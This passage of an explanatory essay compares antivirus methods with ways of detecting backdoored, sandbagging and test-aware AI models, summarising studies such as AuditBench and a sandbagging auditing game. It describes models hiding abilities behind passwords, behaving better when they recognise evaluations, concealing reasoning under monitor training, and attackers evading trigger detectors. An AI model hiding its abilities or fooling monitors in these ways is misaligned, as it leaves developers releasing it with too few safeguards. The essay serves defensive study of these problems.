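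To do so, they train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect's everyday behaviour, but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and rank groups of these prompts by how much the two models' activations differ. The groups with the largest differences should be related to the trigger. One suspect model, for example, quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter.

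For eight models with backdoors, one version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where a perfect ranking would score 1 and a random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The lowest score was for a model whose trigger was an arbitrary string, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble such a string. The team had specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A defender with a less suitable collection would get weaker clues. Some prompts will also rank highest whether or not a model has a backdoor, so somebody still has to decide whether they point to a backdoor or to a harmless peculiarity.

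Haselhorst and colleagues tried an attack on their own method and found that the attack could not hide a backdoor without weakening it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines the weights without running the model and returns one of the trigger's own tokens as its top candidate. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the test triggers, so the rule could not be tuned to them. But when the attacker knew how the method worked, the method recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases, and evading it did not weaken the backdoors.

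Detectors for image generators have had larger false-alarm tests. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a scanner for LoRAs, small files that people share to adapt an image generator to a new style or subject. In each setting of one test, it raised no false alarms on 120 harmless LoRAs, so the true false-alarm rate in each setting was probably below 2.5%. These LoRAs had the same training set-up as the backdoored ones, to check whether the scanner was relying on incidental differences, as Choi's simple malware classifier had.

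### Hidden objectives and deliberate underperformance

Auditors may have to find a hidden objective or habit without knowing what kind of behaviour to look for. Marks and colleagues ran a blinded audit of this kind in 2025. Haselhorst and colleagues consider such audits feasible but laborious.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent for part of the work of finding hidden behaviours in models. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that direct questions did not reveal. The agent's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being tested. The agent's success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained that model, so a detection rate measured on one kind of model may not hold for another.

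Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is especially hard to detect. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before deciding what safeguards it needs, so they could release a model with too few safeguards if it hides an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute organised with two partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse than they could unless the input contained a kind of password, and a blue team had to identify the underperforming models. Unlike in the earlier audit by Marks and colleagues, the red team could design harmless models to provoke false alarms.

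The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models and another 80 in which it could also train them. It estimated how likely each model was to be underperforming on purpose:

| Model | What it really did | Estimate after first phase | Estimate after second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
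| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team said it was confident that only Cedar should go into use. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team was probably less certain than its estimates implied, but its classifications were still wrong.

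Reading the models' answers misled the blue team. An AI agent helping with this found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was "almost exactly 50%". Yew was a copy of a small harmless model, padded to look larger. The blue team had the original for comparison, but it expected a larger model to perform better and mistook Yew's ordinary weaknesses for concealment.

Probes like Anthropic's did better. They correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also responded to harmless habits in Baobab, such as double negatives, and they failed on Oak. The team did not consider the probes reliable.

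The most useful method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its score rose sharply. This revealed Cedar. Later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score on hacking tasks by 35 percentage points, but the team had run out of time to try it on Oak. The training sometimes improved harmless models too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

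Removing the underperformance was therefore easier than detecting it. A developer testing what models can do could apply this training to every model without first deciding which ones are underperforming, much as a computer can restrict every program without deciding which ones are viruses. But the training has to use the same kind of task as the test. Taylor and colleagues also cautioned that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

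The blue team had done better in an earlier practice round, when the red team made little effort to win. It identified one of two underperforming models, had some suspicion of the other and raised no false alarms. The two rounds included only ten models, too few to give reliable error rates, but they show how much the result can depend on the adversary.

### Models that recognise tests

Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass that test, just as malware can evade detection by staying inactive in a sandbox.

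Großmann cites a 2026 experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who trained models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that recognising a test can make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in tests but only 95% in real use, it fails five times as often in real use as in tests.

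A model that recognises a test may be deceiving the testers, or it may only have learned that text resembling a safety test calls for a cautious answer. The measured error rate is wrong in either case. Testers can try to make tests resemble real use, or measure behaviour in real use directly, but Großmann also cites work by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew they were being watched.

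### The conditions that helped antivirus vendors

AI defenders have far fewer specimens than antivirus developers do. EMBER2024 contains data on more than 3.2 million files, while AuditBench contains 56 models that researchers created deliberately. A detector developed on such models may respond to traces of how the researchers made them. But IBM's boot-sector network worked well with only a few hundred examples. Researchers can also make new backdoored models whenever they need them, though they have no comparable supply of models that became deceptive without anyone intending it. Real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, provide some evidence.

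A specimen of a harmful model is also less useful than a specimen of a virus. A checksum can identify every exact copy of the model, which is valuable if thousands of people have downloaded it, but further training changes the weights and therefore the checksum. A model that another company trained from scratch may have the same fault without sharing any recognisable run of bytes, so a signature taken from one wouldn't detect the other.

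The target of detection is also less clear for AI models. A program that infects another file is a virus, but a model's wrong answer does not reveal whether the model was hiding its ability or made a mistake. Großmann points out that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show that a system was misaligned. A well-meant action may cause harm by accident, and a system with bad aims may never get the chance to cause harm.

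This difference is easy to exaggerate, because vendors also detected Trojan horses, which do not replicate, by looking for specific suspicious acts. Monitors for AI agents can do the same. It is still difficult to tell apart identical actions that differ only in their aim, such as an honest mistake and a deliberate one.

A company that runs a model on its own servers may receive better reports than an antivirus vendor, because every request passes through its computers. It can check an agent's actions before they take effect or review them afterwards. Großmann warns that human review of suspicious cases is hard to scale and that audits have found gaps in what working systems monitor. If people download a model and run it privately, the developer may learn nothing about its failures.

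Reputation is also weaker evidence for models than for files. A file's popularity is some evidence that it is safe, but millions of people may use a backdoored model without ever entering the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that an attacker who compromises one widely used model can affect many people who build on it.

Signature scanning could detect a virus only after someone had encountered it. This limitation is still tolerable for many AI failures. If a chatbot gives bad advice about a recipe, the developer can correct the model on its servers for every user at once, faster than antivirus vendors could update their customers' computers in 1991. But if a safety test misses a dangerous ability that a model has hidden, the first sign of the mistake may be the harm the test was supposed to prevent.

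Recovery also depends on the kind of failure. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but cannot recall every copy of the weights it has published. Antivirus software never offered complete recovery either, but it was still worth using because most infections did limited damage. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that can do only limited damage, but it weakens as people give AI systems more authority.

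### Advantages that virus scanners lacked

Access to a model's weights is not in itself an advantage over virus scanning, because a virus scanner can also read the whole program. Analysts can translate a program's bytes into readable instructions, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large model. Defenders who have the weights can, however, experiment on the model by recording its activations, training it further or training another model to imitate it. One worked example can unlock a model's hidden ability, and scanner makers had no equivalent technique. Outsiders who can only send prompts to a company's servers can't do any of this, and Microsoft's scanner does not work on models they can only reach that way.

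Access to the training data could help even more, because a developer can search it for poisoned examples before training begins. But Haselhorst and colleagues point out that people who use a finished model usually cannot observe how others trained it.

Testers can also rerun a saved model under almost identical conditions, changing one word of the prompt and comparing the results. Malware in a sandbox may download new instructions between runs, but a model's weights stay the same until somebody changes them. This advantage is smaller for an AI agent that reads web pages, because the pages can change.

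Antivirus vendors had to judge other people's programs as they found them. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method, can compare versions saved at different stages, and can discard a model that looks unsafe. But if the developer keeps retraining a model until the detector stops flagging it, the result may be a model that evades the detector rather than a safe one. Großmann cites research in which training against monitors of a model's written reasoning encouraged concealment.

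Virus writers tuned their viruses to evade scanners, but a model might become deceptive by accident, without anyone tuning it to evade detectors. Taylor and colleagues thought that such models might be easier to detect than the ones their red team had made, partly because they might reveal a plan in their written reasoning. They also thought that a model able to reason about the tests might adapt to them and be harder to catch. Backdoors, by contrast, generally have human authors, who can study published detectors.

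### Antivirus methods and their AI counterparts

Some antivirus methods already work on AI models with little change, while others have only a partial counterpart or none:

| Antivirus method | Counterpart for AI models | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Signature scanning | Malware scans of model files | Can find known malicious code, but not behaviour the model has learned |
| Blocking a known file by checksum | Blocking a known harmful model by checksum | Works for exact copies |
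| Code signing | Signed uploads of model files | Shows who signed a file and whether it has changed, but not whether its training was clean |
| Heuristics | Backdoor scanners | Promising in tests on a few kinds of backdoor |
| Sandboxes | Test prompts and simulated tasks | Reveal only what the tests set off, and may fail if the model recognises them |
| Behaviour blockers | Permissions and monitors for agents | Work for actions that a clear rule can describe |
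| Tests on malware captured later | None | Researchers have no steady supply of captured deceptive models |
| Repairing infected programs | No reliable equivalent | Training removed underperformance from two models, but safety training left Anthropic's backdoors in place |

The lack of tests on captured models makes it hard to compare detectors fairly. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tried two earlier backdoor detectors on their own collection of models and found lower detection rates than the original papers reported. One of the earlier detectors found no backdoors among six small reasoning models, while Microsoft's scanner found four. But the Microsoft team chose the models and built the scanner that did better, so their comparison is no substitute for the independent laboratory testing that antivirus products undergo.

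Repairing a model is difficult because the developer cannot easily confirm that the repair worked. IBM's integrity checker could verify a repaired program by comparing its checksum with that of the clean original. A developer who tries to train away a hidden behaviour often has no version of the model known to be clean, and may have to rely on the same tests that failed to reveal the behaviour.
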